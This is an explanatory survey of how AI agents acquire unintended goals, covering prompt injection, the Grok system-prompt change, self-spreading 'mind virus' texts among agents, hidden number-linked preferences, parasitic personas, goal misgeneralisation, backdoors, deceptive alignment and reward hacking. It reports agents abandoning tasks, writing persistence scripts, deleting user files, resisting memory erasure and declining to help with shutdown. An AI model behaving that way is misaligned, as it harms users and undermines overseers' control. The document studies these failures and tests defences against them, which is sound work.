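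OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. *The Promptware Kill Chain* makes the stronger claim that the problem cannot be fixed in current language models. It recommends assuming that some injections will get through and limiting what they can do, for example by restricting an agent's actions and what it can store. Anthropic's coding agent now combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both.

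### The change to Grok's prompt

In the best-known case of a hidden instruction in a public AI system, the instruction came from inside the company that ran the system. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Other users had asked about video games or the renaming of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received an answer about attacks on white farmers.

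xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that the company attributed the change to an employee, whom it did not name. xAI reversed the change and Grok's replies disappeared from X. The company also published Grok's system prompts, promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review, and announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

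Grok gave conflicting explanations. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. Later it told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update had overemphasized the topic, which would mean the cause was in the model's weights. A model has no record of how its developers trained it, so Grok probably made up a plausible answer the second time.

The evidence that the prompt caused the behaviour is mostly xAI's own account, since outsiders could not see the prompt at the time. The timing fits that account, because the behaviour began suddenly, lasted a few hours and stopped when xAI restored the earlier text. Golbeck also noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, which suggested a fixed instruction. xAI had blamed an employee's change to the prompt once before, in February, when Grok was instructed to censor criticism of Musk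 and Donald Trump. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI again removed a line from the prompt in July, after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

If xAI's account is right, the instruction was hidden from users and from the people who should have reviewed it, but it did not come from an outsider. It also did not give Grok much of a goal. Grok returned to one subject whatever the question, and there is no sign that it tried different ways of achieving anything or resisted being corrected.

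### Whether an injected instruction is a goal

An instruction can do more when the model is an agent. In the blackmail tests, some models schemed to protect a goal from their prompt. While such a goal is in the context, it can direct a long plan and even give the agent an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. An attacker who injected a similar goal might get a similar result, but the experiments on injection and memory poisoning tested for leaked files, sabotage and biased advice, not self-preservation.

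Most of the false memories in Pulipaka's experiment instead changed the agent's information about what the user wanted. An agent that sends files to a stranger because its notes list this as the user's requirement may still have the goal of helping the user. This is closer to deceiving an employee than to giving a machine goals of its own, though the harm can be just as great.

Both kinds of influence depend on text outside the weights. If the operator removes all of it, the next conversation starts with the same model as before the attack. A goal in the weights would be present in every conversation and could survive training meant to remove it, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did. Restoring a prompt was enough to correct Grok, whereas Anthropic had to retrain Claude to stop the blackmail.

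Removing all the injected text can be difficult. Deleting the original memory would not remove the copies that Yang's agents wrote later, and some injections also copy themselves to other agents. When models in Pulipaka's tests did not act on a false memory, most ignored it without warning anyone, so it was still in storage when a more closely related request came along. Pulipaka's team did not test whether deleting or correcting memories would end the attack. Injected text could also affect a model's weights if a developer later trained the model on records of the agent's work, much as Claude 4 picked up a persona from published transcripts.

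## Ideas that spread from one agent to another

An injected instruction can spread beyond the agent that first reads it. Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's messages and files, so text that includes an instruction to pass it on could spread through a group much as a computer worm does. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An instruction hidden in an email, PDF or web page made the first agent drop its task, carry out the attacker's, and copy the whole instruction into its message to the next agent. To steal data, one agent read the document, a second fetched private records and attached them to the copied instruction, and a third wrote code to send the records to the attacker. When agents could see only part of the conversation, an instruction that did not copy itself struggled to spread beyond two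 agents.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose agents talked in random pairs. The instruction started with one agent and reached everyone in a town of 10 in about 5 turns, and everyone in a town of 50 in about 11. It spread this way only when it also tricked the agents' memory system into rating it as important. Otherwise the agents soon stopped recalling it, and it stopped spreading.

In these attacks, the text simply overrode an agent's instructions. In August 2026 a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested something closer to a science-fiction plot in which one machine persuades others to join a cause. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on to other agents.

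### Six agents on a coding project

In the first setting, six agents worked through a list of programming tasks in a shared workspace. Each could run commands, edit files, message the others and keep a private memory file. The researchers gave one agent a different system prompt, which contained an idea and a drive to spread it, and removed all its tools except messaging. Every agent had 30 turns.

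The researchers tried four kinds of idea: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany), and the supremacy of AI over humans. They classed the first two as mostly benign. It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers evolved the prompts, typically over nine rounds. In each round, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rewrote a pool of candidates, and the team scored each one by how well it spread in four trial runs and kept the best for the next round.

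At the end of a run, each of the other five agents received a notice that its context was about to be wiped, and had one more turn to write down what mattered to it. A separate model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. For the whale idea, retelling a story about whales earned a 1. A 3 required the agent to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a conservation project. The standard is demanding, but a score based on the memory file doesn't measure how the agent would behave later.

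The benign ideas spread among agents running nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. This comparison is slightly biased against the first group, because the team evolved the harmful prompts on Gemini after failing to produce any that worked on Haiku. All the ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

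Agents that adopted an idea acted on it. In one run, Haiku agents designed software for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a run with the AI supremacy prompt, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos, and created a program that copied the manifesto into other files. They also edited a startup file so that the message would reappear. The most serious step was a command sent to the cloud service hosting the agents, which occurred in only 1 of 20 runs. Scripts for spreading or preserving the message were much more common. Infected agents also often discussed converting or "purging" the others, even when both agents in the conversation had started out uninfected.

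The infected agents gave up the user's task and tried various ways to advance a different aim. This looks more like pursuing a goal than anything in the memory-poisoning experiments, where most agents still seemed to be trying to serve the user. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. The infecting message listed persistence among its principles, so the agents that wrote scripts to preserve the cause were following a suggestion. Even the clean agents were told in their ordinary instructions that they might be shut down when the tasks ran out and that only their notes would remain.

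The "benign" label also calls for some caution, because the AI welfare prompt said that losing a thought when the context filled up was a partial death, and asked what rights machines are owed. GPT-5.4 had not adopted AI supremacy, but after conversations about AI welfare, one of its agents wrote in its notes that machines should be protected from arbitrary memory erasure. A model that resists an openly hostile ideology can evidently still pick up an argument for self-preservation, at least in its notes.

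### A chain of forgetful agents

In the coding team, the first agent could keep repeating its message. To test whether an idea could spread without this repetition, the researchers set up a chain of brief meetings. Two agents, each on its own computer, exchanged messages for ten turns. The program then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. One was an identity file, SOUL.md, which the program inserted into the agent's system prompt each time the agent started. Agents could rewrite this file. The arrangement imitates OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents.

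The team put an idea into the first agent's identity file and had it meet a batch of clean agents in parallel. A judge model then read the clean agents' files. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the idea and contained directions likely to make it spread the idea when it next woke. The infected agents then met a new batch of clean ones, and so on, with each round counting as one hop.

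Most of the prompts from the coding project did badly here. Those for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even one agent, and three others lasted ten hops while passing on little of their ideology. The team therefore evolved new prompts on chains of two hops. Some of these kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. With others, the infection rate held up while the message changed:

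- A call for AI rights became a practice of treating the next mind as real, with no mention of rights.
- A claim that agents owe their existence to American civilisation became a remark about depending on Linux computers.
- A doctrine of AI supremacy blended with OpenClaw's standard identity text and ended as an offer to write some monitoring scripts.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the drift partly to this blending and partly to agents retelling the idea in their own words, usually in a form they found easier to accept. The evolved prompts that avoided the drift told each agent to copy part of the text word for word. It is therefore harder for an attacker to spread a particular goal than to spread arbitrary content.

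The researchers asked infected agents questions on related subjects to check whether the ideology had survived. In one question, a user planned to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents and wanted tips on moving to a newer model. An agent carrying the AI welfare idea said it was the wrong one to ask, because its files described a covenant between minds to value each other despite erasure. This was the closest any agent in the experiment came to resisting shutdown, but it was objecting on behalf of other agents and did nothing beyond declining to help.

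The team also evolved texts that prompted agents to take an action rather than adopt a belief. The actions were creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installer from an unknown source. All four spread in both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The texts presented each action as useful or harmless. The text prompting file deletion, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user of a shared machine. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread among Haiku agents.

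Copying errors sometimes helped a text spread. After 20 hops, some surviving versions of the cryptocurrency and installation texts spread better than the originals. Successful changes included softening an order into a suggestion and adding the name of an agent that vouched for the text. The researchers deleted every file except the identity file between hops to make this selection easier to study, so the selection may work less well in ordinary use.

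### How many agents an infected one must meet

Whether an agent passed the text on depended heavily on where it stored it. The table gives the results for the action texts. Its last column shows how many clean agents an infected agent would have to meet, on average, to infect one.

| Where the agent carried the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Sender failed to spread it | Recipient did not take it up | Meetings per new infection |
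|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | n/a | 61% | 1% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

Agents that saved the text only in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it when they next ran, because it was not in the system prompt. Most of these agents never tried to spread it.

The last column is based on how many others each infected agent infects. If an infected agent passes the text on in a fraction *p* of its meetings and meets *m* clean agents, it infects *p* × *m* of them on average. The infection grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1, so the threshold is *m* = 1/*p*. At 55%, each infected agent must meet about two clean agents for the infection to grow, and at 17% about six. If each meets three, an infected agent infects 1.65 others on average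 at the higher rate, and the tenth generation has about 150 members. At the lower rate, it infects only 0.51 on average, and the infection soon disappears.

Real conditions would usually raise the threshold. The team ran most of its experiments on two models chosen partly because they were susceptible, and the agents mostly had little else to do. If half the agents that an infected agent met were immune, the threshold at 55% would double to nearly four. Growth would also slow as infected agents met each other more often, as happened in Lee and Tiwari's town.

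### What makes agents resistant

Some models came close to the immunity assumed in that example. Sonnet 4.6 did not spread any of the action texts, and when the researchers put one into its identity file, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its resistance. Its response to one kind of content is also a poor guide, since GPT-5.4 had not adopted AI supremacy in the coding project.

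Agents with an empty identity file were the easiest to infect. Giving agents programming tasks reduced the spread, but mainly because infected agents kept working on leftover tasks and didn't pass the text on. Agents were more suspicious when the researchers described the meeting as part of a social network. A distinct personality did not protect them, and one agent playing a pirate stayed in character while agreeing to everything.

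The best protection was a short paragraph added to the agent's identity file. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading patterns of thought, and told the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. None of the action texts spread among agents with this warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to clean up the partner's identity file.

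The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could defeat the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Haiku 4.5, none had spread beyond one hop, and one that made a single hop did so only about 5% of the time. This is probably because a text without a clear instruction to spread soon stops spreading, and the warning describes that kind of instruction. The researchers tried this with only one model and with action texts, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might persuade an agent to ignore the warning.

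Two other studies suggest that such protection needs to be in place early. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it accept either everything other agents told it or nothing. Once a belief was established in a population, removing it was harder than preventing it would have been. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent that is unlikely to think of a harmful shortcut may still be likely to follow one presented to it as an established plan. Testing agents one at a time could therefore underestimate how likely they are to take harmful shortcuts as a group.

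Removing this text would end its influence, as with other injected text, but an operator would have to clean nearly all the infected agents at once. Otherwise, the remaining ones could reinfect the clean ones.

### A preference hidden in a number

Warning agents about requests to pass something on might not help if they could influence each other without an obvious message. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thought Virus*. Their method is related to subliminal learning, but works through the text in an agent's context and requires no training. In a given model, some three-digit numbers have a hidden association with an unrelated concept. For example, telling Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

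The team tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and, for each of ten animals, picked the ten with the strongest effect. They told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and to share this with the next agent. The conversation then passed down the chain. The researchers discarded the few runs in which any agent mentioned the target animal, and asked each agent for its favourite animal.

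The preference reached the end of the chain, but weakly. With the lion numbers, the first agent named the lion on average 427 times as often as an unprompted model, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from discussing numbers at all. Compared with conversations about randomly chosen numbers, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and 2.1-fold for the sixth. For the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

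In a second experiment, which tested for harm, the team chose numbers that made the model more accurate ("truthful") or less accurate ("deceitful") on questions about common misconceptions, then ran them through a chain of three agents. At the start of the chain, agents that had discussed the "deceitful" numbers scored 1.0 percentage point lower than those that had discussed the "truthful" ones. At the end, they scored 0.4 points lower. An open instruction to be misaligned had a far stronger effect, reducing accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

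Weckbecker and colleagues showed that a hidden preference can pass through agents that no attacker has tampered with, but the preference is much too weak to count as a goal. The associations between numbers and preferences also differ between models, so a team of different models could pass on a number without the preference. In the experiments so far, the influences strong enough to redirect an agent have been in plain language that a person could read.

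### The recurring persona

The ideological texts that Papadopoulos's team evolved had a similar style, whether they were about whales or world domination. They referred to resonance and echoes, addressed agents as nodes in a network, and described the reader as a carrier of precious memories. They also focused on consciousness and on surviving the next wipe. The researchers call this science-fiction role-play a viral persona. The persona could be common because it helps an idea spread, or because Kimi, which wrote and revised the texts, tends to write that way.

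The researchers asked Kimi for new texts and did not put them through selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the evolved ones. Resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the evolved ones, and talk of an inevitable convergence in 50% and 14%. Selection had not made most of these themes noticeably more common, so they came mainly from Kimi. Four of the five other models tested wrote in much the same style, and only Llama 3.3 mostly avoided it. The wording of the request also had an influence. When the researchers removed wording that emphasised wiped contexts and identity files, the share of Kimi's texts with themes of consciousness or persistence fell to 53%.

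The persona seems to help the texts spread somewhat. Rewriting the harmful ideological texts in plain language usually made them spread less, though the one about American dominance spread better. Rewriting the action texts made little consistent difference. In another test, the researchers found the direction in two models' activations that distinguished texts with these themes from plain ones. Pushing the activations in that direction made the models message other agents more often. The researchers warn that the original texts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which alone could explain this result.

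In both models, the same direction resembled the directions for characters such as an oracle, and in Qwen it was among the least similar to the direction for an assistant. This fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. An infected agent that writes about its fear of erasure may be playing a character that models associate with spreading ideas. If so, its words are poor evidence that it has a drive to survive.

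### Personas that people carried

A similar character had already appeared among the public, without an experimenter designing it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), the writer Adele Lopez read through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found that from early April 2025, ChatGPT users, nearly always using GPT-4o, began to report that their AI had "awakened". These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

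Many of the users then started projects on the persona's behalf, such as posting manifestos and campaigning for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to awaken the same kind of persona for someone else, and "spores", records that would let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of that kind. Some users said they were posting manifestos so that future models would train on them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return and got it back within days.

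This resembles self-preservation in fiction, because the persona asked to continue and people acted to make that happen. But people did nearly all the spreading, choosing which replies to copy, where to post them and when to start again. Their attachment to GPT-4o is enough to explain the campaign. Lopez collected the cases by hand from public posts, which favors the most enthusiastic users and cannot show how common the pattern was.

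Lopez called most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced false beliefs in their users and got those users to produce more personas. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had also criticised the blackmail tests, objected in the comments that people who post a persona's messages because they believe a sentient being needs help are acting out of misguided altruism, and that a host does not usually volunteer for its parasite. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that consent makes no difference, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She reserved the word "parasitic" for cases with tangible harm, but said little about individual users' delusions, partly to avoid exposing those users to hostility.

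Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) treats the pattern of text that gets copied as the parasite, and the persona as only a symptom. A persona could sincerely want to be kind while belonging to a pattern that spreads aggressively, so its apparent intentions would be a poor guide to the danger. Douglas predicted that if selection is at work, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting online. If the personas still looked alike by then, that would count against strong selection.

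Several commenters on *Persona Parasitology* doubted that natural selection was involved. One argued that the behaviour comes from training, which rewards a model for responses that people like, and that the personas have no reproductive cycle for selection to act on. The phenomenon's decline gives this view some support. A forum moderator estimated that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and a commenter who rechecked previously tracked cases found about half still active in December. If the personas could maintain themselves by passing from model to model, the loss of GPT-4o should have mattered less. These figures are rough impressions rather than systematic counts.

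The word "parasite" seems useful for describing how a text can spread because of what it leads its readers to do, whether or not anyone intends it. The word is misleading if it suggests that the persona planned its own survival. Papadopoulos's team found themes like Lopez's in texts that Kimi wrote on request, which suggests that language models in general tend to produce these themes and that they need not come from a common source.

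### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak and looked like a good place for a mind virus to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined a collection of about 1.4 million posts dated up to March 2026. They removed a spam campaign that accounted for half of the posts, searched the rest for language about spreading a message or rewriting an agent's instructions, and had a model check the results. This left about 2,000 posts, from some 400 accounts, that seemed to be attempts to start a mind virus.

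They found no idea that spread very successfully between agents. One post asked agents to write in a particular forum, save the request in memory and attach the full invitation to everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the activity that made the request appear to catch on. A few other agents did as the post asked, but no others seem to have picked up the idea from them. When the seven accounts stopped, the forum soon went quiet.

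The best candidate for an idea that spread between agents was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose installation command overwrote an agent's identity file. Activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But other agents posted the installation instructions fewer than ten times, and human owners may have spread some of the religion because it was also popular with people online. The search relied on explicit language, so it could have missed subtler influence.

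An experiment on a private imitation of Moltbook gave a similar result. The team evolved posts for Haiku and Gemini agents to read, and some infected their first reader. But the infected agent's own post, which mixed in ideas from the rest of the site, never infected a second agent. The team had some success only when it added ordinary malicious software. In this version, the post recommended a program that replaced the identity file of any agent that ran it. With Gemini 3 Flash, it spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time.

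Attackers also currently have easier methods. On an open network, they can send posts directly to every agent, and in most current teams, taking over one agent gives access to the machine that all of them share. A self-spreading idea would be more useful to attackers inside a company where only a few agents read outside text and the agent with valuable permissions is several steps away from them. Agents in a real system already passed goals to one another during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

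## A wrong goal without an outsider: the CoinRun agent

An AI system can acquire an unintended goal even when nobody has tampered with its data or instructions and every reward it receives in training is correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

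### What the agent learned

The agent was a neural network whose only input was the picture on the screen. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so it could not succeed by memorising a route.

The agent still reached many of the moved coins, because they were often in its path. To find out whether it was aiming for them, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and compared their agent with a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping. Over 50,000 levels, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the program 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

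In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the moved coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed. Langosco's agent, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so it may have kept a weak attraction to coins.

"Get to the end" is only a guess at what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall that was always next to the coin. Langosco's team tested this with a wall the agent could pass through, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

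A little variety in training largely prevented the failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. In Shah's version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and these kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

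### Why the reward cannot decide

In every training level, the agent gets the coin exactly when it reaches the end of the level. A reward for reaching the end would therefore have given the same total as the reward for getting the coin, however the agent played. Training adjusts the network only according to the reward received, so it would have made the same adjustments with either reward. The reward therefore did not make the network more likely to learn to pursue the coin than the end of the level.

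Armstrong's team defines goal misgeneralisation by comparing an agent with two others, one that maximises *R* and one that maximises *R′*. In the training situations, the agent behaves much like both. In the new situations, where those two would behave differently, it behaves like the one that maximises *R′*.

Other tendencies of the learning process, known as inductive biases, determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco's team expects training to favour goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin and steering towards it. The preference is sometimes hard to predict. When the team trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

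A small mathematical model shows how a slight initial preference can grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of behaving. The model uses policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, which is proportional to exp(*η*ᵢ), and training adjusts the numbers *η*ᵢ. If policy *i* earns an average reward *r*ᵢ and the whole mixture earns *r̄*, then reward-maximising training changes *η*ᵢ at the rate

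*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear from the mixture. If two policies both earn the maximum, the bracketed term is the same for each, but the one with the larger *w*ᵢ grows faster, and its lead widens as long as the mixture still includes a worse policy. In this model, an agent that starts out slightly more inclined to run right than to seek coins would become more so, even though both policies earn the same.

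The two goals need not agree perfectly in training. Shah's team designed a game in which an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields for protection. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

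Langosco's team found something similar with an agent that needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the team made them plentiful, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, and occasionally got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It had learned to pursue a means as if it were a goal. Staying in operation is a means to almost any goal, so an agent might conceivably come to value it in the same way, but none of these experiments tested for that.

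If the reward fits more than one goal, information about which goal is intended has to come from elsewhere. Armstrong's team let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward, then used a proprietary algorithm to work out two candidate goals. A person picked the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents on the situations where they fall furthest short of the best achievable score. The results are promising, but current versions of the method do not always prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

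Adding variety has a more basic limit, because designers must first think of what might vary. Shah's team points out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In their example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings the way its user prefers.

### Wrong rewards and lost skills

Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent's reward was correct and the agent scores badly on it once the coin moves. It also differs from a loss of competence, since the agent still dodges enemies and clears obstacles. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that this second distinction matters because an agent normally becomes more reliable as it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions, but an agent with the wrong goal would pursue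 that goal more effectively.

These failures can be hard to tell apart, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together. Shah's team discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training included few harmful requests, so it may have learned to be informative whatever the request, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice directly. People outside OpenAI cannot tell which happened without seeing the ratings.

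### An agent that followed a bad guide

In another of Shah's examples, goal misgeneralisation left an agent open to outside influence. The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner bot programmed to visit the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

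Shah's team then paired the agent with a bot that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot too, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than if it had moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. Nobody had rewarded it for following itself, but whenever a partner was present in training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had led to the same behaviour.

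Researchers set up the CoinRun failure deliberately, but this one turned up in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. Whoever controls the agent's partner can direct the agent without changing its weights or planting a trigger. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow them.

Prompt injection may work partly through a similar fault. Genuine user messages in training both carry the user's label and sound like a user. A model could therefore learn to obey the style instead of the label, which would fit the finding by Ye's team that style had more influence.

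### Backdoors as chosen misgeneralisation

Much like the CoinRun agent, a model with a backdoor behaves as intended in the situations its developers check and competently does something else in others. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, compares such models to deceptively aligned ones. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Any clue that training is over would then act like a backdoor's trigger. The main difference is that an attacker makes a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training.

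The comparison with CoinRun fits some newer backdoors better than ordinary ones. In a typical poisoning attack, the planted examples show the model what to do when the trigger appears. They remove the ambiguity that the CoinRun levels left, and the model learns correctly from corrupted data. But an attacker could also leave the ambiguity in place and rely on the model's own tendencies, as Evans's group did in the Terminator experiment described in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. The comparison is almost exact there, because the experimenters chose how the model would misgeneralise without showing it any bad behaviour.

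The way to remove a fault depends on where it came from. ARC analysed a defence in which the defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's behaviour and flags any input for which most of the new models give a different output from the suspect model. This works in theory if the trigger is rare and random, because the samples probably won't include it. ARC doubts that it would work against deceptive alignment, because training a new model could produce the same fault. The CoinRun results support that doubt, since Langosco's team trained its agents several times from different random starting points and they misgeneralised in the same way.

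### Is there a goal inside?

Two years before the first CoinRun results, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out a theory of how a trained system might acquire its own goal. Training searches for weights that score well on the designers' objective. The network it finds might itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. For example, if all the doors in training are red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might acquire the inner objective of reaching red things. The paper compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children.

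The theory also describes how self-preservation could arise without an outsider. A mesa-optimiser that understood its training would have an instrumental reason to perform well, because training would change its objective if it performed poorly. In a version from Shah's team, the system behaves well because it knows that it might otherwise be shut down. In training, it would act exactly like a system with the intended goal, so both would earn the same reward, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. Neither paper demonstrated such a system.

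Hubinger and his co-authors stress that a system can behave as if it has a goal without containing one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no objective and doesn't search for anything. Langosco's team says its experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and Shah's definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. The CoinRun agent may have learned little more than a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles.

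In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of Langosco's maze agents. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, it usually went to the cheese. Predictions based on three measures of distance were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent apparently had at least two goals, and which one it pursued depended partly on how close the cheese was.

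The team also found 11 channels, or sets of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen, though they could not send it everywhere. This is good evidence that a trained network can represent what it is heading for. It does not show that the agent has a mesa-objective, because the team did not show that the agent compares possible plans.

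### Language models

Similar failures occur in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on problems with shuffled answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model got 82% right. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems even after training on the set where A was always correct.

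Some models could still do the maths. One correctly worked out that two juice boxes differed in price by $2, which was option D, but answered A. A judge model found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning supported the right answer but its final choice was wrong in 66% of cases. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning, found this in 19%.

The habit also spread beyond maths. When asked to choose a career, the most affected model picked "earning money by killing people" over honest work in 84% of samples if it was option A, and never if it was option B. After further training on shuffled maths problems, it still did so 70% of the time. The test used only this one question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option. Every training answer was correct, so a developer checking examples one by one would find nothing wrong, whether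 the pattern arose by accident or an attacker planted it.

Barzdukas's team built a language model that could answer as either of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected Alice, who refused them. Because the researchers had installed both characters beforehand, the result shows that such selection can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

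Always choosing A is hardly a goal, because the model does not adapt its actions to bring about any outcome. Hacker-Opus, Anthropic's reward-seeking model, came closer to having a goal, but a faulty reward helped produce it, since the training tasks rewarded cheating.

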